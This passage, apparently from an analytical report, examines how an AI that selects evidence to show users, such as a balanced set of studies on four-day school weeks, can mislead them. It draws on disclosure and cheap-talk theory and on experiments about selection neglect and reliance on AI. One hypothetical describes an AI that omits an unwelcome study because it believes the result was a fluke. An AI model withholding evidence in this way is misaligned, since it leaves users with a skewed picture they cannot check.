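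In these calculations, a greater chance of bias only weakens the evidence. That can change when the source adapts to suspicion. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who commissions a study and then influences the report with some probability. It shows that raising this probability can benefit the receiver, because a wary receiver is harder to persuade and the sender may have to commission a more informative study.

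### Three studies on each side

An AI that always shows three studies on each side will produce a three-and-three display with probability 1 whether the literature divides 16 to 4 or 10 to 10. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the parent learns nothing about which division is true. The same holds for every division with at least three studies on each side. The parent can rule out only a nearly unanimous literature, such as 18 to 2, and only if the AI would have broken the format in that case.

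Suppose a parent mistakes the six studies for a random sample from a literature of twenty. There are 38,760 ways to pick six studies from twenty. If the literature divides evenly, 14,400 of those selections contain three studies of each kind, compared with 2,240 if it divides 16 to 4. The parent would therefore multiply the odds on an even split by 6.4, when the right multiplier is 1. If the parent instead thinks a fixed format and a random sample are equally likely, the multiplier is about 1.3, which removes most of the error. Experiments are needed to find out whether people make any such allowance.

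A stated count of sixteen against four should change the parent's belief more, although the parent has to take the count on trust. If the AI is right nine times in ten about which way a literature leans, the count has a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as the verdict in the earlier example and for the same reason.

The parent can still learn a good deal from the studies themselves. If the citations are real, at least three studies found a loss, so a school official who says that no study ever has is mistaken. The parent may also see a possible reason why results differ, for example if all three losses came from districts that cut teaching hours, although that pattern might not hold across all twenty studies.

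How much the parent can learn from the studies' quality depends, again, on how the AI chose them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman with many pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only a few. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither party gains by changing), the salesman always reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest item shown. Similarly, the AI might show the three strongest studies on each side. If the three that found a loss are all small and badly designed, the parent can conclude that any others that found a loss are no better. The parent can't conclude this if the AI shows the first three it finds.

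Journalism has a version of the same problem. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2014) models a journalist who asks a random expert for an opinion and then invites the interest group on the other side to reply. The group can reply only if it has recruited an expert. The experts are either unanimous and correct or evenly divided. If recruiting is worthwhile only when experts are divided, readers can take a two-sided report as a sign of real disagreement. But when the stakes are high enough, both groups recruit whether or not experts are divided, so every report has two sides and readers learn nothing from it.

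Suppose experts are unanimous 80% of the time. Shapiro measures readers' ignorance by the average squared error of their beliefs, which is 0.25 for someone who has read no news. Reports that always give two sides leave it at 0.25, while a report of one random expert's opinion lowers it to 0.09. Even a partisan journalist can inform readers better than a balanced one, because the partisan invites a reply only when the random expert said something unwelcome, so readers can infer from a reply that the expert's opinion was unwelcome.

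Shapiro also explains why balanced reporting persists. Opinionated journalists like to run one-sided reports when the expert agrees with them, so an unopinionated journalist can avoid suspicion by always giving both sides. A company that worries about accusations of political bias has a similar reason to make its AI show three studies on each side. The parent would learn more from an AI that gave two sides only when the evidence was divided, because the parent could then tell from the format whether it was.

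### How scepticism can force disclosure, and when it can't

A source that wants to persuade someone may change what it shows if that person is suspicious. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent or make a claim such as "at least six", but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, every seller with any apples states the true number, even a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

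Milgrom proved a similar result for the salesman when the buyer can take in unlimited data. In every equilibrium of his model where the buyer would respond sensibly to any report, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. By this reasoning, the parent could assume the worst about any study the AI leaves out, so the AI would have to show every study.

The argument depends on several conditions, and an AI and its user meet few of them. One is that checking takes no effort. The parent can confirm in a minute or so that a paper exists, but judging the paper is harder. Grossman sets aside cases where the facts are hard to explain, such as a doctor's contribution to ulcer research that would take years of medical training to understand. Many of the facts that distinguish a good study of school weeks from a poor one are also hard to explain.

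Buyers must also know which way the seller wants to push them. They know that an apple seller wants the box to seem full, but a parent using a third-party app may not know whether its developer prefers four-day weeks or five. Telling the parent might help less than expected. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) studies a seller who discloses information selectively to steer buyers towards more profitable products. If the seller is forced to reveal which products are profitable, it can no longer steer buyers, so it has less reason to disclose anything else.

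The condition that fails most clearly is that the buyer knows what evidence the seller holds. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested dropping this condition by making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not harm the firm if released. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, use an assumption associated with Dye's paper, that a source may have no information and can't prove that it has none. Silence is then ambiguous, because a source with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

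Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, but only half of sellers know how many theirs holds. The sellers who don't know must stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who know they have few apples also stay silent, which lowers the average for silent boxes. Buyers end up valuing a silent box at about 41 apples, and any seller who knows of more than that says so. If 90% of sellers know their number, the figure falls to about 24. Buyers' scepticism still leads sellers who know they have a high number to disclose it, but many low numbers stay hidden.

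An AI can't prove that it searched and found nothing. A parent who assumes the worst about everything the AI doesn't mention may be penalising it for omitting studies that don't exist.

Escudé (2023) models a sender who searches in secret and can misreport the results only within limits. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. Even when scepticism works this well, it can't reveal a study that the AI never found.

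### A curator that makes mistakes without a motive

Disclosure models assume a source that wants the receiver to believe something and adjusts what it discloses when the receiver doubts it. Many of an AI's omissions are probably unintentional, for example because its search index lacks district reports or ranks much-cited papers higher. In those cases, the parent's doubts can't make the AI disclose more, because it isn't withholding anything. The parent also has no reason to assume the worst about the missing studies, since they needn't favour either side.

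The parent needs to estimate how the search is tilted. In the earlier example, 80% of studies find a loss if there is one and 20% do if there isn't. The AI's search might be twice as likely to turn up a study that found a loss, perhaps because striking results attract more links, even though nobody intended this. Three displayed studies that all found a loss would then have a ratio of about 19, not 64. If the search were equally tilted towards studies that found little effect, the same three studies would have a ratio of 216, because the search was less likely to show them.

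The parent can therefore correct for a known tilt. If the parent thinks both tilts are equally likely, the ratio is about 26, so not knowing the direction still removes more than half the value of the evidence. This means an honest AI with an unknown tilt can be less useful than one with a known bias.

An adviser can also select evidence misleadingly while wanting what the user wants. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision maker who share the same goals but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker has a stronger incentive to look for evidence, but reveals less of what turns up. If training had left an AI confident that four-day weeks are harmless, it might leave out a study that found a loss, believing the result was a fluke that would only confuse the parent. Changing the AI's goals would not fix this, since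 it would already want what the parent wants.

### What a second source adds

Courts rely on two opposed lawyers because each has a reason to bring up what the other would prefer to leave out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when such competition brings out all the relevant information. One party may be enough if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties want and what facts to ask about. Competition is generally not enough if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, but it can make up for some of what they lack when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the version Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise, all the relevant information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

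A parent fits the description of a poorly informed decision maker, so opposed sources could be valuable. A district that wants a four-day week has good reason to mention that sixteen of twenty studies found little effect, and a parents' group that opposes it will look for the other four. A balanced answer from an AI resembles this contest, but a single AI presents both sides, so if it leaves out a study, no opponent has an interest in supplying it.

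Using a second AI to argue the other side would restore some of the competition, but neither AI can disclose a study that both have missed, and both might leave out evidence that suits neither side. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when the only question is which of two boxes holds the diamond, but that real problems often have more than two sides. The study on teaching hours, for example, implies that the effect depends on how a district organises its four days, so an advocate for either side might prefer to leave it out.

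Adding sources can leave a decision maker worse off. Kartik and colleagues find that when neither disclosing nor concealing has a cost, each source reveals exactly what it would have revealed alone. If disclosure is costly, each source reveals less when others are present, which can hurt the decision maker even when the sources have opposite aims. If concealment is costly, each source reveals more when others are present. Their example of a concealment cost is the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

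Both of the model's penalties, for disclosing evidence and for concealing it, have counterparts in AI systems. A company that trains its AI to be brief penalises disclosure, because every added study makes an answer longer. Concealment is penalised when a company audits answers and marks them down for missing studies. According to the model, a second AI would help more when concealment is penalised, though only if AI systems respond to these penalties as the model's senders do.

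### Statements that the user can't verify

The apple seller's claims are credible because the buyer can count. If nobody could count, the seller would say "100" every time and the buyer would ignore it. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it can't be verified and sending it doesn't itself affect either party's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey information, but only coarsely, with the sender in effect reporting which of several ranges the truth falls in. In the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are closer.

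Suppose the AI knows what share of studies found a loss, while the parent initially considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The AI wants the parent's estimate to be 10 points too high. If the parent believed exact figures, the AI would add 10 points to each, and the parent would learn to subtract them, so the AI can't credibly report exact figures. When both parties measure their losses by squared error, the most the AI can credibly convey is whether the share is above or below 30%. If it wants to shift the estimate by only 5 points, it can convey three ranges. At 25 points or more, the parent should ignore it.

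According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when two parties have common interests there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, while cheap talk is worthless when their interests are directly opposed. If an AI wants only to inform the parent, its motives therefore give the parent no reason to doubt it when it says "sixteen against four." It could still have miscounted, so how much the parent can rely on the count depends on the AI's record of accuracy.

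*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable claims, like the apple seller's label, and cheap talk as two extremes of a continuum. Most of what an AI tells a user falls between them. A citation is near the verifiable end, and the count of sixteen against four is further from it. A bare verdict and the claim "These are the most important studies" are both close to cheap talk. A balanced answer gives the parent more to verify than a verdict does, but how much the verified studies should change the parent's belief depends on the AI's claims about how it selected them.

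## Experiments on whether people allow for missing evidence

If an AI always shows three studies on each side, a parent can learn nothing from the even split, but will realise this only by thinking about how the AI chose the studies. Economists call it selection neglect when people treat the evidence they see as if nobody had selected it. Many experiments on selection neglect show people numbers instead of studies, so that researchers can calculate exactly what a careful person should conclude.

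### Estimating an average from selected numbers

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew the numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150 and showed the participant one of them. The participant guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and the computer then showed more of the numbers, favouring those on the same side of 100 as the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100 and added lower ones only when needed to reach a minimum of three. The participant then estimated the average and could earn up to €18 for accuracy.

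Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Someone who had guessed "above" could work out that each missing number was 50, 70 or 90, averaging 70. In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130, but counting each of the two missing numbers as 70 gives a best estimate of (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. The median estimate among the 74 people in this condition, called Selected, was 120. Another 40 people, in the Control condition, saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the missing ones, and their median estimate was 110.

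So people could do the arithmetic when all the numbers were on the screen. Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 meant the person fully corrected for the missing numbers and 1 meant they only averaged the visible ones. The average score in the Selected condition was 0.49. An earlier set of experiments, with fifteen numbers instead of six, showed the same pattern.

Individuals differed widely from the average. Of the 224 people who took part in Selected or one of two variations on it, 51 (about 23%) typically gave the average of the numbers they could see, as if the missing ones didn't exist. Many others typically corrected fully for the missing numbers, and most of the rest were inconsistent from one task to the next. A lopsided selection of studies might therefore mislead some parents much more than others.

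### Why people overlook what is missing

Enke's results suggest that much of the neglect arose because participants never thought about the missing numbers, rather than because they thought about them and struggled to correct for them. When he asked participants directly what average to expect from numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly.

In one follow-up, 75 people saw four numbers out of eight, and the computer picked most of them at random, regardless of the participant's guess. Participants had no slant to correct for, but they still should have counted each of the four missing numbers as 100, the average of all the possible values. If the visible numbers averaged 130, for example, the best estimate was 115. Many participants again averaged only what they saw. This version is closer than the original to the position of a parent who sees six studies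 out of twenty and has no idea which way the others lean. That parent should keep some of their initial view rather than treat the six as the whole literature.

Another follow-up made the arithmetic harder but kept the missing numbers just as easy to work out. In a simple version, every number was either 70 or 130. In a complex version, the high numbers were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150, and the low ones were still 70. In both versions, anyone who had guessed "above" knew that a missing number had to be a 70. Yet people neglected the missing numbers more in the complex version, by 0.2 to 0.3 on Enke's scale. Cutting the draws from six to two reduced neglect by a similar amount. Enke thinks the calculation used up attention that people might otherwise have given to the missing numbers. Reading six summaries with different samples, tests and school districts takes more effort than averaging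 four numbers, so the detail that makes a balanced answer informative might also distract the parent from what it leaves out.

Enke reduced neglect by telling 72 people to pay attention to the draws that the computer had not shown them. Their average neglect was 0.30 and their median was 0.10, while both were 0.50 in a group without the hint. An AI that told the parent how many studies it had left out might have a similar effect. But the people in the experiment could work out roughly what the missing numbers were, while a parent who hears only that fourteen more studies exist doesn't know what they found.

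Another 75 people practiced on six tasks, learning the true average each time, but they still neglected missing numbers as much as everyone else in the tasks that followed. In the earlier experiments, participants also saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same selected numbers, and most kept their own estimates.

### Silence, bad news and other people's investments

The computer in these experiments had nothing to gain from its selection, but sellers do. In the theories of Grossman and Milgrom, buyers respond by assuming the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information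 unless they received repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions.

It is not clear why feedback seems to have helped in this game and not in Enke's. Perhaps players learn faster when they can see another person profiting from their mistakes. Either way, the parent is unlikely to get much feedback, because nobody tells them which studies the AI left out.

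Records can also be selective when nobody is trying to persuade the people who learn from them. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had participants play an investment game in which they could study the outcomes of other people's investments. This record leaves out the projects that earlier investors rejected, so it makes investing look more profitable than it is. Participants showed strong selection neglect. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors reject more bad projects and so leave a record that looks even better. The neglect was milder when investors' information was more closely correlated.

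The research literature could mislead people in a similar way. If journals, search indexes and the AI each select for striking results, the studies that reach the parent will be less typical than if only one did, and a parent who assumes they are typical will make a bigger mistake.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, in *Some Conditions (Not) Affecting Selection Neglect*, give further laboratory evidence of the problem and use the news as an everyday example. News media concentrate on dramatic and rare events, and people who estimate the crime rate from the news may not allow for this. Chatbot users don't know how the AI chooses studies, just as newspaper readers don't know exactly how editors choose stories. Many of Enke's participants ignored the selection rule even though they knew it exactly. It would be surprising if people corrected more accurately for a rule they had to guess,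 although an obviously biased source might make them more suspicious than a neutral computer does.

### A school merger with half the arguments missing

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, used a more lifelike problem than the average of six random numbers, and one that people could have strong feelings about. They asked 1,261 people in the United States to read an article about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up, and to recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Two other groups read the neutral point and only one set of arguments, with one group reading those for merging and the other those for staying separate.

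In the control group, 55% recommended a merger, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against it. Yet people who had read only one side felt just as adequately informed and just as competent to decide as the control group did. They were also slightly more confident that their recommendation was right, averaging 71 on a 100-point scale against the control group's 65.

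This is close to the test of the relocation claim that the school week example called for. The researchers drew different selections from a single set of arguments, and readers' conclusions followed the selection. One objection is that people who had never heard of the school could not have known what was missing. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this as a limitation but reply that people are often in the same position outside the laboratory. A parent asking about four-day weeks for the first time could be. Still, readers could have guessed that the other option had arguments in its favor, and their answers suggest that few gave that possibility much weight.

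Half of the people in the one-sided groups then read a second article containing the arguments they had missed. Most kept their original recommendation (64% of those who had first read the case for merging and 68% of those who had first read the case against), but their confidence fell. Together, the two groups then recommended a merger about as often as the control group, and Gehlbach and colleagues think this shows that sharing information can lead to agreement. The combined figure is weak evidence for that, because an average of about 55% across the two groups had also recommended a merger before the second article, when the groups disagreed most. Still, about a third of people changed their recommendation after reading the second article, so an early one-sided selection doesn't necessarily fix a person's view permanently.

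### AI summaries that lean one way

Experiments with AI have mostly used summaries with a visible slant. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 participants looked at search results on drinking raw milk, adding fluoride to water, eating artificial sweeteners or eating genetically modified food. The researchers varied whether the AI summaries emphasised benefits or harms and where on the page they appeared. Participants then rated the practice on scales such as harmful to beneficial, and said whether they supported a related restriction, such as one on the sale of raw milk.

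Their views shifted towards the summary's framing. The main effects ranged from .017 to .052 in partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that an experimental factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. By the usual rule of thumb, .01 is small and .06 is medium. These effects are modest, but people saw the summary only once, and many would already have had opinions on the subjects.

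People who know less about a subject may be easier to influence. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received search answers that favoured or opposed it, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. Both had less effect on participants who had already come across ranked-choice voting. The school researcher would probably be protected in the same way.

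In both experiments the researchers slanted the answers deliberately, but a slant can also arise when the user asks a neutral question and the AI replies accurately. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports on research in which people read chatbots' summaries of historical events. The summaries were factually accurate, so a user who checked every sentence would have found no errors, but reading them still subtly shifted people's social and political opinions.

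These experiments show that summaries can influence people, but they give less evidence about which feature of the summary is responsible. A summary that stresses the harms of raw milk can differ from one that stresses the benefits in which facts it includes and how strongly it words them. In the terms used for the school week, the effect could come from completeness, representativeness or emphasis.

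### How much of the influence comes from facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated whether people respond mainly to an AI's tone or authority, which would make its choice of facts matter less. They recruited 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory, gave their reasons for believing it and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and rated their confidence again.

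In the standard version of the first study, belief fell by an average of 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

| What the AI did or what participants were told | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
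| The AI tried to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about thirteen in the other versions. In a second study, a single message written for the participant lowered belief by 11.8 points, which showed that conversation was not essential. Belief fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated.

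Costello and colleagues note that the first study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so tone or a persuasive aim may have had smaller effects. Removing facts also removed sources and detailed reasoning, so it is hard to say which of these mattered most. But the main result agrees with other research they cite. AI canvassers in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections became much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from making factual claims, and on British political issues the most effective instruction was to use many facts.

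This is somewhat encouraging for defenders of balanced answers, because people seem to respond to evidence and not just to an AI's say-so. But the AI picked the evidence that changed their minds, so someone who controls which facts people see may have more influence over them than someone who only announces a conclusion. This supports the relocation claim without assuming that people are gullible.

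It also does not show that the participants failed to allow for the AI's selection of facts. They had just written out their case for their own theory, so they were not relying on the AI for both sides and had less reason to discount its arguments. Their beliefs were also mostly poorly supported, so the AI's facts probably left them better informed. No version of the dialogue gave people different selections of facts from the same body of evidence, and Costello and colleagues list selection among the features that future experiments should vary.

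### Which gaps readers notice

A reader who notices that something is missing can ask for it or discount the answer. It seems easier to notice a missing side than a missing study. Anyone who has heard people argue about gun control expects two sides and will notice if an answer gives only one, but the parent has no reason to expect a study on teaching hours.

The political neutrality research by Stray and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. They asked participants to write what they liked or disliked about each AI answer, then used language models to sort the comments. The table shows two of the complaints among people who rated an answer very low.

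| Type of answer | Share of ratings that were very low | Of these, share calling it one-sided | Of these, share mentioning cherry-picking or omitted counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for one side | 14% | 60% | 7% |
| The model's usual answer | 7% | 49% | 8% |
| Balanced | 4% | 45% | 5% |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of all ratings that came with each complaint. About 8% of ratings for answers arguing for one side were very low and came with a complaint that the answer was one-sided, compared with about 2% for balanced answers, which had a paragraph for each side. So readers complained more often when a side was missing. Complaints about omitted evidence came with about 1% of ratings or less for every type of answer.

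These are not detection rates, because Stray and colleagues did not count how many answers left out important evidence. The sorting also covered only people with strong reactions, so others may have noticed gaps without complaining. The issues were questions of value, on which readers would expect arguments more than studies. The claim that missing studies are harder to notice than missing sides of a debate is therefore an inference rather than a finding.

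People can fail to notice even that an answer leaves out the side they disagree with. Participants rated an answer that argued only for their own position as about as fair as a balanced one, with an average difference of no more than 2%. Among people who liked a one-sided answer, 14% praised it for presenting both sides. Sorting errors may account for some of that 14%, but the result is consistent with the school merger experiment, in which readers who saw half the arguments felt fully informed. People seem to notice a missing side mainly when they already know it and care about it.

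The gap readers are most likely to notice is a missing side, and a balanced answer includes both. Of the people who liked a balanced answer, 66% mentioned its balance. A parent who sees three studies on each side may also be reassured, and so wonder less about the other fourteen than if the AI had shown only studies that found a loss. But among those who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 10% objected that it treated unequal positions as equal.

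### A balanced answer with one study missing

None of the experiments above gave people a credible, balanced answer that left out an important study. The laboratory tasks used abstract numbers, the school merger groups saw either one side or everything, and the AI summaries on food and voting openly favored one side. The results support the relocation claim for lopsided selections, but a careful AI that represents both sides and misses one useful study is a harder case.

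Researchers could test whether people allow for missing evidence by giving some parents a balanced answer about the school week that includes the study on teaching hours, and giving others the same answer without it. They would need to record what parents plan to ask the school as well as what they believe about the average effect.

Another comparison could test representativeness by showing some parents three studies on each side and others four that found little effect and one that found a loss. If people neglect selection, those who see three on each side should think researchers are more divided. Every parent would see some evidence on both sides, so the effect would probably be smaller than in the school merger experiment, where the groups that saw only one side differed by about 65 percentage points.

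It would also help to let some of the parents ask the AI follow-up questions, which readers of the school merger article could not do. Asking how many studies there are might remove most of the difference between the two displays.

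## Experiments comparing AI evidence with AI verdicts

The people who read half the arguments about the school merger mostly drew the conclusion those arguments suggested. But no comparable group received only a recommendation, so we can't know from this experiment whether a verdict would have misled people just as much. Testing the parity claim requires both groups. Several experiments come close to this comparison, most of them on fact-checking. The closest is from Google DeepMind.

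### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied raters who check whether AI-written sentences are accurate. A second AI could show the raters evidence (quotations it had selected), its reasoning from that evidence, its judgement of the sentence and its confidence in that judgement. The researchers tested different combinations of these in ten conditions, each with a separate group of about 72 raters.

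The comparison used 280 items on which the AI had low confidence, 0.62 or less on a scale up to 1. The idea was to let the AI decide the high-confidence cases and send the rest to people. This is a sensible use of raters' time, but the results may not carry over to questions that are easy for an AI.

Raters who saw evidence along with search results were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unassisted raters. The AI had also judged each item, but the raters who saw evidence weren't shown its judgements. On items the AI judged correctly, these raters scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. On items it judged incorrectly, they scored 64.0%, and the evidence did not detectably lower their accuracy.

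Raters who saw everything except the AI's confidence, including its reasoning and judgement, scored 86% when the judgement was right, better than those who saw only evidence. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. This is overreliance, where people follow an AI when it is wrong and do worse than they would have alone. Showing a judgement with a confidence score had a similar effect. Overreliance seemed to lessen in a debate condition, where raters saw two outputs with opposing judgements.

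These results favour showing evidence without a verdict, at least on hard items. However, evidence no longer helped raters once they had practised the task, possibly because they had learned to find it themselves. If so, evidence mainly helps beginners, who probably include most people who ask a chatbot about school weeks.

### A wrong verdict can come with good evidence

The study doesn't settle the parity claim, mainly because Jain and colleagues sorted the items by whether the AI's judgement was right, not by whether its evidence was good. They note that the evidence may be valid even when the judgement is wrong. For example, an assistant might quote the right passage and then misread it. A rater who sees just the passage avoids the mistake only because the researchers hid the part that contains it.

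Bad evidence could therefore have had a large effect that the 64.0% average doesn't show. For example, if the evidence was good in 80% of the cases where the judgement was wrong, and raters were right 70% of the time with good evidence and 40% with bad, their overall score would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64%. Bad evidence would have lowered their accuracy by 30 points. These figures are invented, but the study doesn't rule them out.

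The researchers also protected raters from some of the mistakes that matter most in a balanced answer. They guaranteed that the quotations were verbatim, so the assistant could not invent or misquote a passage, whereas a parent reading six summaries has no such guarantee. Raters could also see search results, so they could look beyond the quotations if those were poorly chosen.

The study's warning to raters about the AI concerned the ratings it displayed. The warning gave them no particular reason to ask what the AI had left out, which people in the experiments on selection neglect often failed to consider.

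### Explanations, passages and links

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to check claims using passages from a search engine, explanations from a language model, or both. People with explanations worked faster than people with passages and were about as accurate overall. But they trusted the explanations too much when the explanations were wrong, and people given both were no more accurate than people given only the passages.

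The explanations supported the model's view of each claim, so they combined a verdict with reasons. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied the answer and its supporting material separately. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. Every response gave an answer, right or wrong, and some added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

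| What came with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The scores in the last column are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped in both cases, though many participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

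The sources in this experiment were also more reliable than the verdicts. The researchers found them by asking a search-based AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. The links it returned were real and relevant, and their contents were mostly accurate, so participants who followed one could often discover when Theta was wrong. If the AI had found three unreliable pages supporting a wrong answer, the links might have misled participants further.

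Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself, 30.3% of participants reached the right answer, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Readers can therefore catch an error in a summary if its figures conflict, but they can't detect a missing study this way.

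In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied when people turn to evidence. Their 208 participants judged claims while seeing an AI's prediction, and could easily open the documents behind it. The researchers varied the type of explanation, the AI's certainty and whether its advice was correct. Participants relied on the documents in every condition. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a prose explanation, but returned to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

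*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reprints the study, adds that participants agreed with the AI on 50% of the trials in which they used the evidence and 64% of the others. The documents may have changed some participants' minds, or participants who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at them.

Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to work out from the text how reliable each source was. So some people do think about the quality of the evidence they are shown. But the experimenters took all eight claims and their documents from an existing dataset, and no AI chose what participants read, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have fared with a poor selection.

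In these experiments, people were least likely to be misled by an AI's mistakes when they had text that the AI had not written. The six summaries in the balanced answer are in the AI's words. Unlike Theta's explanations, they aren't written to support one conclusion. But unless the parent opens the papers, the summaries may pass on the AI's errors more like explanations than like retrieved passages.

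### Showing the case for every option

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", the idea that decision aids should show evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. Two experiments tested the idea in 2024, with different results.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 people predict whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence was the house's features, such as age or location, and how strongly a simple statistical model counted each one for or against a price. The researchers picked twelve houses so that the model was wrong about six.

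| What participants saw | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with the model's mistakes by about 20 points. It also reduced agreement with the model's correct answers, but this drop was much smaller among people who could compare the evidence for all three prices. That group also made the best-calibrated predictions, meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to the outcomes.

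The evidence could still mislead people badly. For one house whose correct price was high, every feature supported a medium price, and some counted strongly against a high one. In a smaller follow-up in which people explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, which was the model's conclusion, although nobody had told them so.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant advantage in showing people evidence instead of a recommendation. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group had no help, and the others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence on request. He scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower was better and always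 answering "50%" would score 0.25. The groups scored 0.173 with only a recommendation, 0.185 with only evidence, 0.200 with no help and 0.230 with the buttons, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Kornowicz describes participants' engagement with the evidence as superficial, which may be a little harsh, since 63% of the group with buttons opened both sides in all four rounds. Participants' explanations of their estimates are a better sign of shallow engagement. Those without help mentioned about three of the person's characteristics on average, while those with buttons mentioned 1.6. People who saw the evidence may have let the AI decide which characteristics mattered, which is the kind of dependence the relocation claim predicts.

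The model in this experiment was also not much better at the task than unassisted people, so its evidence could add little. In both experiments, the evidence was a list of characteristics that participants could already see, whereas a parent doesn't start with a list of all twenty studies.

### Two advocates or several answers

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a two-sided format with real scientific evidence. They gave 68 people claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two AIs argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was deliberately wrong about half the time.

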